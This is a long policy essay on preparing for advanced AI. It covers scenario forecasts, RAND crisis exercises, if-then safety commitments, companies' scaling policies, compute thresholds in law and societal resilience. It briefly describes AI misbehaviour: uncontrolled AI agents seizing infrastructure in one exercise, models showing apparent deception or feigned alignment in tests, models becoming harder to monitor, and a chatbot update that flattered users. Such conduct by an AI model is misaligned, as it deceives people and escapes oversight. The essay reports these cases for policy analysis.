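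Several objections concern predictions that nobody can grade objectively. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* counts more frequent model updates as a success, but one reader had taken the original prediction to mean daily or weekly retraining. Another, commenting on the LessWrong copy, pointed out that nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes wrong. A third doubted that success on separate coding tasks is a good guide to software engineering ability, an assumption on which much of the scenario's timing depends. An outside panel could have graded the qualitative predictions with less temptation to be generous.

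Other critics reject the story altogether. *My AI Predictions for 2027* calls it "way off" and predicts that AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself at the end of 2027. This disagreement is useful because readers will be able to check both accounts against events in little more than a year.

### *AI 2040*, a scenario for a recommended policy

In July 2026, an overlapping team published the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, which they present primarily as a recommendation. In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, and humanity delays it until 2040. Companies make their AI research public, which lets other countries check what they are doing and dozens of firms catch up. The great powers also accept a standoff in which each could destroy the other's computing facilities. The team compares this plan with four others the United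 States might follow.

The team wrote a story rather than a list of proposals because they think most AI policies fail what they call "scenario scrutiny". A writer who tries to describe, step by step, a plausible world in which a policy succeeds will often find that the policy is less likely to work than it seemed, or that it has unpleasant side effects. For a treaty that bans large training runs, for example, the writer has to decide who inspects the data centres, what happens when an inspector is refused entry, and why a government that is ahead would sign.

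The method gives less protection than it appears to, because the writer also controls the other characters. If the plan needs a cooperative Chinese leader in 2029, the writer can invent one. Opponents would test the plan harder, but the team acknowledges that people have little reason to do that work for a rival's policy.

Officials should also read the dates in the two scenarios differently. The dates in *AI 2027* were close to Kokotajlo's own median forecast when the team started writing. *AI 2040* includes a 2029 agreement that its writers want but do not expect, and it predicts what would follow from that agreement. If no such agreement is signed, nobody will be able to test those predictions.

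### A two-hour crisis, step by step

In a tabletop exercise, players have to make the decisions themselves and discover that others in the room disagree. RAND has used a format called "The Day After" for decades. According to *Strategic Information Warfare*, RAND researchers applied the format to nuclear proliferation before they used it for attacks on information systems. The current series, "Day After AGI", puts players in crises involving advanced AI.

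*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions in detail. In each, ten to sixteen people sit around a table for two hours, without having prepared. They play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the American president, and the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. Players represent their department's interests but need not imitate real officials. The crisis takes place 12 to 18 months in the future, and players assume that anything the scenario does not mention is the same as today.

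The session then runs as follows:

1. An expert briefs the players on a huge cyberattack. Somebody has taken control of vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and 26 people have died in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who did it.
2. The players ask questions, discuss who is responsible, and recommend a response and ways to prevent another attack.
3. A second briefing moves the story on by a week. Uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. They have spread around the world and are taking over factories, and nobody knows what they want.
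4. The players decide what to do now, and then judge their first response in the light of what they have learned.
5. In some sessions they also work backwards, asking what the government could have done beforehand to prevent the crisis or limit the damage.

Notetakers record the issues that decisions depended on, the capabilities players wanted, and the playbooks (written plans for who does what) they lacked. Analysts compare the notes from several sessions and publish the common findings.

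The format can be repeated many times. RAND's Rich Girven reported in October 2025 that his team had run 52 sessions drawn from nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of sessions in the "hundreds". A synthesis that RAND published in 2026 covers 26 games played between June 2025 and February 2026, using five scenarios that range from a cyber crisis to energy politics on the Korean peninsula.

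Other organisers use the same basic method with different people or more time. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with fifteen to twenty senior officials playing cabinet members. In Canada, the exercise behind CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* lasted a full day and split participants from government, universities and business into groups. A longer session gives people time to work through the consequences of a decision, but a deputy minister is much more likely to be free for two hours than for a full day.

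### What players wanted and where they got stuck

In the robot scenario, players struggled most to work out who had attacked. If China was responsible, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to deter or pre-empt China around Taiwan. If an AI agent had acted alone, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks and stop the agent spreading. They could not prepare to fight China and cooperate closely with it in the same week. Some therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening the defences of military communications.

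Players in every session also wanted to shut down the machines most at risk, but did not know which machines those were or whether the government could shut them down. Private companies own most of them, and many come from abroad. Smith and colleagues list several missing playbooks, including ones for targeted shutdowns, rapid diplomacy, continuing to develop defensive AI during an attack, addressing the public, and deciding when force is permissible against an AI agent.

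Players disagreed about the public messaging plan. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines as a kind of civil defence. Others feared that civilians would smash equipment the government needed for the recovery. Players in only one of the four sessions pointed out that the agents might have compromised the telephone and internet links on which all these plans relied.

Other scenarios exposed different gaps. In Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, 119 participants in ten sessions responded to a pandemic caused by an AI-designed virus. They gave the highest priority to disease surveillance and early warning. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes seven sessions in which a Chinese influence campaign exploited American anger about AI and job losses, then escalated to physical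 attacks on AI facilities. Players struggled to distinguish protest from foreign interference in time to respond. State and local officials would probably face such a campaign first, but they had no clear line of communication with federal agencies.

RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* draws on a separate set of 26 games, in which players struggled with economic crises. Players in nearly all of them expected AGI to displace workers faster than retraining schemes or unemployment systems could respond. Income tax receipts would fall just as more people needed help. Players also found no easy answer to competition with China, because adopting AI faster to keep up could make unrest at home worse, while slowing down could reduce the country's economic and political influence. RAND's recommendations include live monitoring of the labour market,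 emergency funds approved in advance, and playbooks for dealing with AI companies that have become very powerful.

These lists are a good source of questions for a government to investigate, but a poor guide to spending, because players did not have to pay for anything they requested. They had no reason to choose between a secure telephone network and a team of AI analysts. The scenario also shapes the requests, since players who don't know who attacked them will naturally want better ways of identifying attackers. Smith and colleagues plan to give later players some of the capabilities that earlier ones wanted and see whether the crisis goes better. That would be much stronger evidence than the requests alone, especially if other groups faced the same crisis without those capabilities.

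### Whether exercises improve later performance

Emergency managers have run exercises for decades, but it is hard to tell how much they help. In a 2017 review of research on health emergency exercises, Elena Skryabina and colleagues found that participants generally learned from the exercises, felt more confident and identified weaknesses in their plans. There was much less evidence about how participants later performed in real emergencies.

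It is hard to tell whether exercises improve disaster response, partly because disasters are rare and no two are alike. Cities that run many exercises may also have more money and staff, so a better response does not prove that the exercises helped. Participants' confidence is a particularly weak measure, because an exercise can raise it without improving their decisions.

Even an accurate rehearsal can do little good. In July 2004, federal, state and local officials in Louisiana rehearsed their response to a fictional hurricane, Pam, that flooded New Orleans. When Hurricane Katrina flooded the city thirteen months later, many of the resulting plans were still unfinished. Congressional investigators found that officials had only partly applied the exercise's lessons.

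There is even less evidence for AGI exercises. RAND's reports record what players discussed and wanted, which is useful for research, but they do not compare how officials perform with and without the training. A government could test this fairly cheaply by randomly choosing half of a group of officials to attend a session, then putting the whole group through an unfamiliar simulated crisis some months later. Observers who did not know who had trained could record how long each team took to contact the right agency and how often it gave an order it had no legal power to give. This would not prove that the training works in a real crisis, but it would be better evidence than a questionnaire at the end of the session.

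### How scenarios and exercises go wrong

People tend to overestimate how likely a vivid story is. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would also break off relations. This group gave a higher probability, which can't be right because the first group's estimate should already have included a break with an invasion. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made it easier to imagine.

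An organisation has probably made this mistake if details from a story start appearing in its plans as assumptions. A budget might name 2027 as the year of superintelligence because that is when it arrives in *AI 2027*. By January 2026 the AI Futures Project had published a post correcting common misunderstandings about its forecasts. Organisers can check for the problem by asking people to estimate the probability of an event before and after they read a scenario. If the estimate jumps but the readers can't name any new evidence, the storytelling probably caused the change.

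Organisers also tend to invite people they know. Smith and colleagues looked for a wide mix of agencies, but found some players through recommendations and among officials already interested in AI. Of the 50 people who played the robot scenario, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest came from RAND, universities and think tanks, so no group included anyone representing the companies that build robots or run water systems. Eleven of the officials were in the same session, and nine of the twelve players in another session were junior analysts.

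This failure is easiest to spot when people ask questions that nobody at the table can answer. Players in all four sessions wanted to know which machines they could shut down, and an engineer from a power company could have partly answered that in a few minutes. Agreement between sessions is also weaker evidence when similar people attended all of them. RAND's economic games included business and civil society leaders as well as former officials, which makes their common findings more persuasive.

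Nobody acts on many of the findings from exercises, as happened with those of the Crimson Contagion pandemic exercise in 2019. RAND is outside government, so it can only publish its recommendations, and it usually addresses them to policymakers in general. When findings are ignored, the same gap usually turns up in one report after another. Players in the 2025 robot sessions asked for faster ways to identify an attacker, and RAND was still recommending them after the influence campaign games ended in April 2026. Both scenarios were designed to make the attacker hard to identify, so some repetition was inevitable. But it would be a bad sign if a government had sent officials to both and could not name anyone responsible for the problem. The simplest remedy is to have an official with a budget attend the exercise and reply in writing to each finding by a fixed date.

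Scenarios about conflict may also make conflict more likely. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe six sessions they ran in which China announces a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year. An American company then claims to have built it already and asks for government support. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it bypassed normal government procedures. Those who worried more about the safety of AI itself were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China.

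In RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), David Frelinger and Karl Mueller warn that treating AGI as a race with a single winner can make countries behave unpredictably and misread each other. Officials who would handle a real crisis could pick up that assumption from a game built on it. The evidence for this is only suggestive. Predd and colleagues found that players' beliefs correlated with their recommendations, but not that the game had changed those beliefs. By contrast, players in the robot scenario asked for a private channel to Beijing once they learned that the attacker was an AI agent.

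A facilitator can watch for when players stop asking whether being first would bring a lasting advantage and argue only about how to win. The facilitator can also check the options that staff give them. If every option is a way of getting ahead of China, players will choose one, and the notetaker will record a preference for competition that the organisers built into the game.

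## Fixing in advance the conditions for action

Officials can spend much of a two-hour crisis exercise arguing about who may order what. They could settle some of those arguments beforehand by agreeing on a condition for action, an observable event or measurement that triggers a specified response. For example, a river town might decide in the dry season to evacuate its lowest streets once the water reaches four metres at the bridge. The town then doesn't have to predict the date of the flood or win over the council while the water is rising.

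For AI, such an agreement is a compromise between acting early and waiting. It can be signed both by people who expect dangerous capabilities next year, and so expect the safeguards to follow soon, and by people who think those capabilities will never come, and so expect it to require little more than some tests.

### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) describes commitments that if an AI model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and that the developer will, if necessary, delay releasing or developing the model until they are. Karnofsky had helped METR work on the idea in 2023, when the first companies adopted such policies, and he took the name "if-then commitments" from another paper.

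His main example is a model that can replace an expert adviser on weapons. The "tripwire" is the ability to guide a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The person he imagines has a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. A developer whose model had this ability would have to ensure that determined users could not get such advice from it and that terrorists were very unlikely to steal its weights. A developer who could not do both should not even store the model.

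A workable condition has five parts:

1. A measurable sign. People who disagree about AI must be able to agree on whether it has appeared.
2. A test that detects the sign in time.
3. A stated measure, specific enough for an outsider to see whether anyone has carried it out.
4. Someone bound to act.
5. A penalty for not acting, large enough to matter to a company with billions of dollars at stake.

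The test is hard to design. The ideal experiment would give novices a model and see whether they could build the weapon, which nobody can allow. Researchers can instead set laboratory tasks with a harmless pathogen, or have a human expert play the AI over a chat service to find out where advice helps most. These studies are slow and expensive, so most developers ask the model questions about biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on easy questions is probably far from the tripwire, but one that does well may or may not be dangerous. So as models improve and developers need to know whether they are dangerous, these questions stop being informative.

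Karnofsky also suggests a buffer, so that developers act when a model is approaching the tripwire rather than when it has crossed it. A rough calculation shows how large the buffer might have to be. If a capability doubles every *D* months, developers test for it every *T* months, and the safeguards take *L* months to install, then

alarm level = dangerous level ÷ 2^((*T* + *L*) ÷ *D*).

Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can complete tasks that take a skilled person 100 hours. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, tests are run every three months, and safeguards take six months to install, the alarm should be set to go off at about 21 hours. If progress becomes twice as fast, it should be set at about four and a half hours. A buffer that wide will produce false alarms, and a company facing an expensive delay will have reason to call any alarm false.

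Karnofsky expected companies to make voluntary promises first, auditors and industry standards to follow, and regulation to come perhaps two years later. He did not expect these promises to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities for long. He also thought that fixing conditions in advance was poorly suited to harms that build up through many small incidents, because no single test result marks their arrival.

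### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, with stricter safeguards for more dangerous capabilities. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the original text required the company "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the safety procedures. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

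In May 2025 the policy led Anthropic to apply its third level of safeguards to Claude Opus 4, because the company could no longer rule out that the model would give the kind of help with weapons that Karnofsky describes. Anthropic had the safeguards ready, so this did not test the promise to pause.

Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now emphasises a safety roadmap, regular risk reports, outside review of those reports, and recommendations for the whole industry. An appendix covers commitments related to competitors.

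Anthropic's main reason for easing its policy was competition. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member preferred flexible responses over a binary trigger. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments.

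Critics saw a company abandoning its best-known safety promise. Readers of the same post on LessWrong argued about whether if-then commitments had ever implied pausing even if rivals did not. One reader thought it would be odd to read "if needed, we will delay" as "unless other groups are not also delaying". Both sides can cite Karnofsky's primer, which also recommends escape clauses for companies whose rivals refuse to cooperate.

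Competition is a serious reason to doubt that one company's pause would make the world safer. But Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, when the promise helped distinguish it from them. Outsiders may learn more from the new risk reports than they did from the old policy, but the reports do not commit anyone to stopping.

### OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous capabilities into levels, the highest being "Critical". Under the early version that the Carnegie Endowment primer quotes, OpenAI could release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and could develop it further only if that risk was "high" or lower. The April 2025 revision requires safeguards for a model with Critical capabilities during development as well as before release.

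In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 1 September OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model at that level.

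Because of the rating, OpenAI limited Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers and made the public version refuse advanced requests for help with hacking. But the rating did not end development or keep Astra off the market. OpenAI began releasing it to selected organisations on 3 September, two days after the announcement, and planned to offer it to paying ChatGPT users within days. OpenAI did pause training later that month, but in response to an incident.

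This did not clearly breach even the old rule, which applied to the risk that remained after safeguards. Good enough safeguards can make that risk much lower, even for a model with Critical capabilities. OpenAI, which profits from the release, itself judged whether the safeguards were good enough. Its condition specified a sign to watch for and a measure to take, and OpenAI took that measure, but no independent person had the power to decide that the safeguards were inadequate.

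### Conditions in law

A law can bind companies that would rather not commit voluntarily, and it can penalize those that don't comply. GovAI traces the EU AI Act and New York's RAISE Act partly to the companies' own frameworks, so some of the shift from voluntary promises to regulation that Karnofsky hoped for has happened.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, assess and reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a developer that fails to comply up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer may argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. The Commission may also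 designate models trained with less computation as posing systemic risk.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers large developers whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and requires them to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is small compared with the cost of training such a model. In Illinois, Governor JB Pritzker signed a frontier AI law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026.

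The thresholds in the EU and New York mostly trigger process rules, and crossing one does not by itself require anybody to stop. A mistaken threshold therefore does fairly little harm. But if a developer's safeguards turn out to be poor, regulators need some other power, and enough evidence to use it.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that such duties will restrain an unwilling company. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's SB 53 law and kept its own policy alongside that framework. He sees no way to specify a risk report that a determined company could not game.

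### Why training compute goes out of date

Legislators use training compute because it is one of the few things about a model that people can know before the model exists, when no one can yet test it for dangerous capabilities. A developer has to plan and pay for the computation in advance, and an auditor can check the total from the number of chips and how long they ran.

But training compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, and the relationship between them changes. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods cut the compute needed to reach a given level of ability by two thirds each year. Matching a model that took 10²⁵ operations to train in 2024 would then take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ in 2026. The new model would be just as dangerous but fall well below the EU's threshold. To keep covering models of that ability, the Commission would have to divide the threshold by nine in two years.

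Developers can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, which transfers much of the large model's skill for far less computation. The total for training computation leaves out the computation a model does while it answers. Cheaper chips let more companies cross the reporting threshold with models that are no longer remarkable. Regulators can therefore miss dangerous models and receive reports about harmless ones.

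The Commission can change its compute threshold without new legislation, but to know where to set it, officials have to measure what models at different levels of compute can do. Compute is most useful for deciding which models to test first.

### The proposals of 30 November 2026

The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI published new proposals for conditions on the same day. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI that builds AI, and "pacing the frontier". He still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

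Amodei's speed limit concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better models. He wants to prevent models from building their successors without human involvement or understanding, but he does not want to ban the ways companies already use AI in this work, such as writing code to filter data. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes a passage in which he suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could make the wait much longer. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he would also pace the frontier by blocking the training or release of models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in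 safety and security".

Anthropic will wait only 14 days for now, as an experiment. It has also delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the delay helped the company find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reports that the company has moved dozens of employees to security, safeguards and alignment and is moving more than 100 others. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay and the company will extend it if its progress on safety is unsatisfactory.

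Olle Häggström, who wants AI companies to stop unilaterally, calculates that a 14-day wait for each generation of models would add only 84 days if nobody can stop AI after six more generations. On the same assumption, Amodei's proposed legal wait would add 360 to 540 days. Both totals probably overstate the delay, because the company's researchers could keep working with older models during each wait. The legal wait could still give evaluators two or three months to examine a model before the company uses it to help design the next one.

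Outsiders cannot easily assess the delay to pretraining. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asks whether Anthropic had just finished training some models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Another replies that an employee would probably expose such a pretence. The January date also has the same weakness as OpenAI's judgement about Astra, because Anthropic decides for itself whether its progress is satisfactory.

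In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman propose two principles. The first would limit how far superintelligence exceeds human intelligence, though the limits could rise as safety techniques improve and human capabilities grow. The second would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, Altman and Brockman would focus on "monitorability", or how reliably people can monitor what a model does, because more capable models have become harder to monitor.

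To set the thresholds, they favour combining other tests with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* words that actually come next in a text, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

A model that gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction. (In practice, models predict pieces of words.) OpenAI has decided to publish its progress on this measure, although competitors could learn from it.

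Perplexity measures ability more directly than training compute does, but it has some of the same problems. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for shared measures in an essay on 22 November, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). He acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. OpenAI also calculates its figures on internal code, so outsiders cannot check them.

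| | Amodei | Altman and Brockman |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | A model with significantly greater capabilities, or one that reaches a set threshold | Thresholds based on perplexity and other tests |
| Measure | A wait before it can help to build new models; no training or release without matching safety gains | No progress past a threshold without sufficient safeguards |
| Who decides | Government agencies or testers they license | Developers, through shared standards |
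| If a company refuses | The government could block the model | Not stated |

Altman called his proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter, as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports. Amodei's plan is closer to a workable condition because it gives an outside body the power to act, though legislators would still have to define "significantly greater capabilities". Representative Greg Casar, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), wants to go much further and has proposed a federal bill to ban superintelligence.

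### Signs nobody can measure

A condition for action does little if people can argue indefinitely about whether it has been met. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on LessWrong, imagines a 2020 commitment to pause AI development if a system shows behaviours such as what looks like deception or pretending to be aligned. The writer argues that models have now done, or nearly done, everything such a commitment would have listed, yet companies have continued. A developer could reply that the behaviour appeared only in an artificial test, or that the model was imitating deception in its training data. A commitment that specified the test, the number of trials and the acceptable failure rate would leave much less room for this argument.

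Even a precise test cannot prove that a model lacks a capability, because the model may do better with different prompts, further training or extra tools. The agreement therefore has to state what happens when the result is unclear. Anthropic in 2025 and OpenAI in August 2026 both took precautions because they could not rule a capability out. Acting on that basis is better than waiting for proof that the capability exists, but the rule will trigger more often as models improve, and companies will be tempted to replace it.

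### Thresholds that move

People find it easiest to promise a burdensome measure when they don't expect to need it soon. As the sign that would trigger the measure approaches, they learn more about the danger and about how much of a burden the measure will be. New evidence about the danger is a good reason to change a condition, as it was for the American rules on recombinant DNA, but changing it because the measure has become burdensome defeats the purpose of setting it in advance.

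These reasons can be hard to tell apart, since a company will often have both. The company could let outsiders judge by publishing its evidence for a change six months before the change takes effect. It could also require an independent body's consent to weaken a condition, but not to tighten one.

The LessWrong post suggests that companies should behave as if they had written their commitments several years ago. This would stop them from quietly raising the threshold for action, but somebody would have to decide what the old commitments would have been. A critic writing those commitments today already knows which signs have appeared, and could easily choose only those.

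### Competitors who are not bound

A company may refuse to pause because it thinks a less careful rival would take its place. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post gives the example of a company that puts the chance of a good outcome at 80% if it develops advanced AI quickly itself and 60% if somebody else does. Such a company would expect stopping alone to make the world less safe.

The answer changes if its example might persuade others. Suppose the chance of a good outcome would be 95% if everyone stopped, and stopping alone has a probability *q* of bringing that about. Stopping is then better when

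0.95*q* + 0.6(1 − *q*) > 0.8,

which means that *q* has to exceed about 57%. Few executives would put it that high. But the 80% and the 60% are a company's estimates of its own virtue and its rivals' recklessness. If every company believes that it is the most careful, all of them will continue, even though all of them would prefer a general stop. Häggström rejects the calculation and argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do.

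A company could instead promise to pause if its main rivals do. The company gives up little if they refuse, and they have a reason to agree. *There Is a Solution to AI’s Existential Risk Problem* discusses a treaty in which governments make the same bargain. One objection it covers is that countries would race to the brink and hope they could stop. A safety margin would reduce that danger, but each country would also need to know whether the others had stopped.

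Companies have the same problem on a smaller scale. OpenAI complains that it must make consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. Embedded evaluators could help by confirming that a rival has paused. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit them, but Mowshowitz reports that neither company yet gives them the full access an employee has, partly to protect its intellectual property.

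## Building the capacity to respond, and measuring it

Agreeing when to act doesn't help if nobody can carry out the measure. A government might decide to isolate its benefits computers as soon as it detects an AI-assisted attack, then find that nobody on the night shift knows how. It takes years to train staff, build backups and pass emergency laws, but officials can start without knowing when AGI will arrive or which harm will come first. According to *Planning and Preparedness*, a common finding of RAND's research on AGI is that people have to develop the tools and plans for a crisis long before it happens.

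### Resilience

A developer that trains its model to refuse to help with an attack cannot stop a rival's model from helping. Bengio and colleagues therefore treat resilience as part of "defence in depth", the use of several layers of protection so that none has to work perfectly. For example, firms that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, and organisations can require a person to approve an AI system's important decisions.

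Layers of defence work very well if they fail independently. If three independent layers each miss 20% of attacks, only 0.8% (0.2³) get past all three. But layers often share a weakness, such as reliance on the same cloud provider. If a shared fault disables all three in 5% of attacks, and each layer still misses 20% overall, about 5.4% get through, nearly seven times as many. A ministry that buys three security products should ask whether they depend on the same data centre.

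Bengio and colleagues call current efforts uneven and largely untested, and tools for detecting AI-generated content are still immature. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, is unsure whether such tools or regulation can keep up with deepfakes. It suggests that people may come to rely on large technology companies, rather than government, to verify information, and it wants people of all ages to learn to evaluate AI-generated content. Teaching this is sensible and fairly cheap, but people who learn to doubt everything may also doubt a real emergency warning.

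*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) describes a tension between coping, which preserves an existing system, and adapting, which may mean replacing it. After a cyberattack, for example, a tax office can restore its old computer system or build a better one. People waiting for refunds need the old system back this week, but if it is restored, the next attacker may get in the same way.

### Adapting to new capabilities

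Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, argue that controlling who has a dangerous capability gets harder as training gets cheaper and more developers can afford it. Strict control can also block useful applications. They therefore look at what people could change between a capability appearing and the harm it causes, and group the options into avoidance, defence and remedy.

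A criminal might want to use AI to shut down a water company. The police can deter him by making the attempt too risky, which is avoidance. If he does try, the company may already have repaired the fault in its software, which is defence. If he succeeds, engineers can run the pumps by hand while tankers supply the hospitals, which is remedy. Those engineers are also useful after a power cut, so spending on remedy depends least on forecasts about AI.

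For Bernardi and colleagues, resilience is society's capacity to keep repeating a cycle of three steps:

1. Identify, forecast and assess the risks that advanced AI creates or makes worse.
2. Identify possible responses and assess them.
3. Carry out the appropriate ones and measure how well they work.

They think this cycle is especially hard to run for AI because the technology changes quickly, its effects could be very large, and its use can lead to harm indirectly. Speed seems the most serious of these problems, and slow studies were already a weakness of the Office of Technology Assessment.

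In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues that governments should strengthen defences before a new AI capability becomes widely available, because she doubts that they can stop it from spreading. A new capability usually appears first in a few expensive systems and spreads later, as costs fall. Toner calls the interval an "adaptation buffer".

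A rough formula shows how long the buffer might last:

years available = log(first cost ÷ cost an attacker can afford) ÷ log(factor by which the cost falls each year).

Suppose a capability costs $100 million to develop at first, and an attacker can spend $100,000. The cost has to fall a thousandfold before the attacker can afford it. That takes a little over six years if the cost falls to a third of its previous level each year, and three years if it falls to a tenth. A vaccine factory might be ready in either case, but a new power grid probably would not be. However, the formula applies only if attackers have to develop the capability themselves. The buffer ends immediately if a developer publishes the weights of a model that already has the capability, or if a thief steals them.

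Adaptation also moves much of the cost from the people who build AI to the people it might harm. The water company pays to defend itself against a product somebody else sells, and a small company may not be able to afford that. Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to controls on AI itself, and this shift in cost is a good reason to keep both.

### Releasing AI gradually

OpenAI has long argued that releasing AI is a way of preparing for it. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), Sam Altman wrote that a gradual transition gives the public, policymakers and institutions time to understand what is happening and adapt. The company calls this approach iterative deployment. It releases a system, sees how people use and misuse it, fixes the problems, then releases a stronger one.

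An early example of staged release was GPT-2, a model that wrote text. OpenAI published the smallest of four versions in February 2019 and the largest that November. In between, it worked with outside researchers to look for misuse and reported no strong evidence of it. Real use has revealed problems that testing did not prevent. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it made the chatbot flatter users too heavily.

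The main objection is that gradual release also entrenches the technology, as Collingridge would have expected. While officials study the effects, companies rebuild their work around AI and customers come to depend on it. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users complained that they had lost a companion, and the company soon restored the old model for paying customers. A regulator who tried to withdraw such products altogether, rather than move people to a newer one, would face far more resistance.

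Defenders of gradual release reply that without it, laboratories would keep improving AI in private, and the public would eventually face a much larger change with no experience of the earlier systems. They add that a company that held back would leave the market to its rivals. This second argument is partly circular, because each company's release puts pressure on the others to release too. ChatGPT's success in late 2022 alarmed Google's management and led it to hurry its own products.

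The reply is convincing for reversible harms that appear early and on a small scale, as flattery did. It is much less convincing for an engineered pandemic, where the first clear evidence could be the disaster itself, or for a gradual loss of professional skills, which people might notice only once they could no longer manage without AI. Developers can reduce the risk of entrenchment by keeping the model on their own servers and admitting users in stages, starting with people who can fix weaknesses. Society also learns little from a release if the developer keeps the records of misuse to itself.

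### Plans for workers and public finances

AI companies have also proposed ways to help people who lose their jobs. OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) suggests a public wealth fund that would give citizens a share in the gains from AI, trials of a 32-hour week without a pay cut, and taxes that rely less on wages. It also proposes that governments plan how to contain dangerous models that nobody can withdraw.

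OpenAI's most useful idea for governments that distrust forecasts is a safety net that expands automatically. Extra help would begin when agreed measures of disruption, such as unemployment or wages, crossed a threshold, and end when conditions improved. AI companies have adopted similar conditions for acting on dangerous capabilities. Legislators would still have to choose the thresholds and find the money. A national unemployment rate could also stay below the threshold if AI eliminated most of the jobs in one town while the rest of the country did well.

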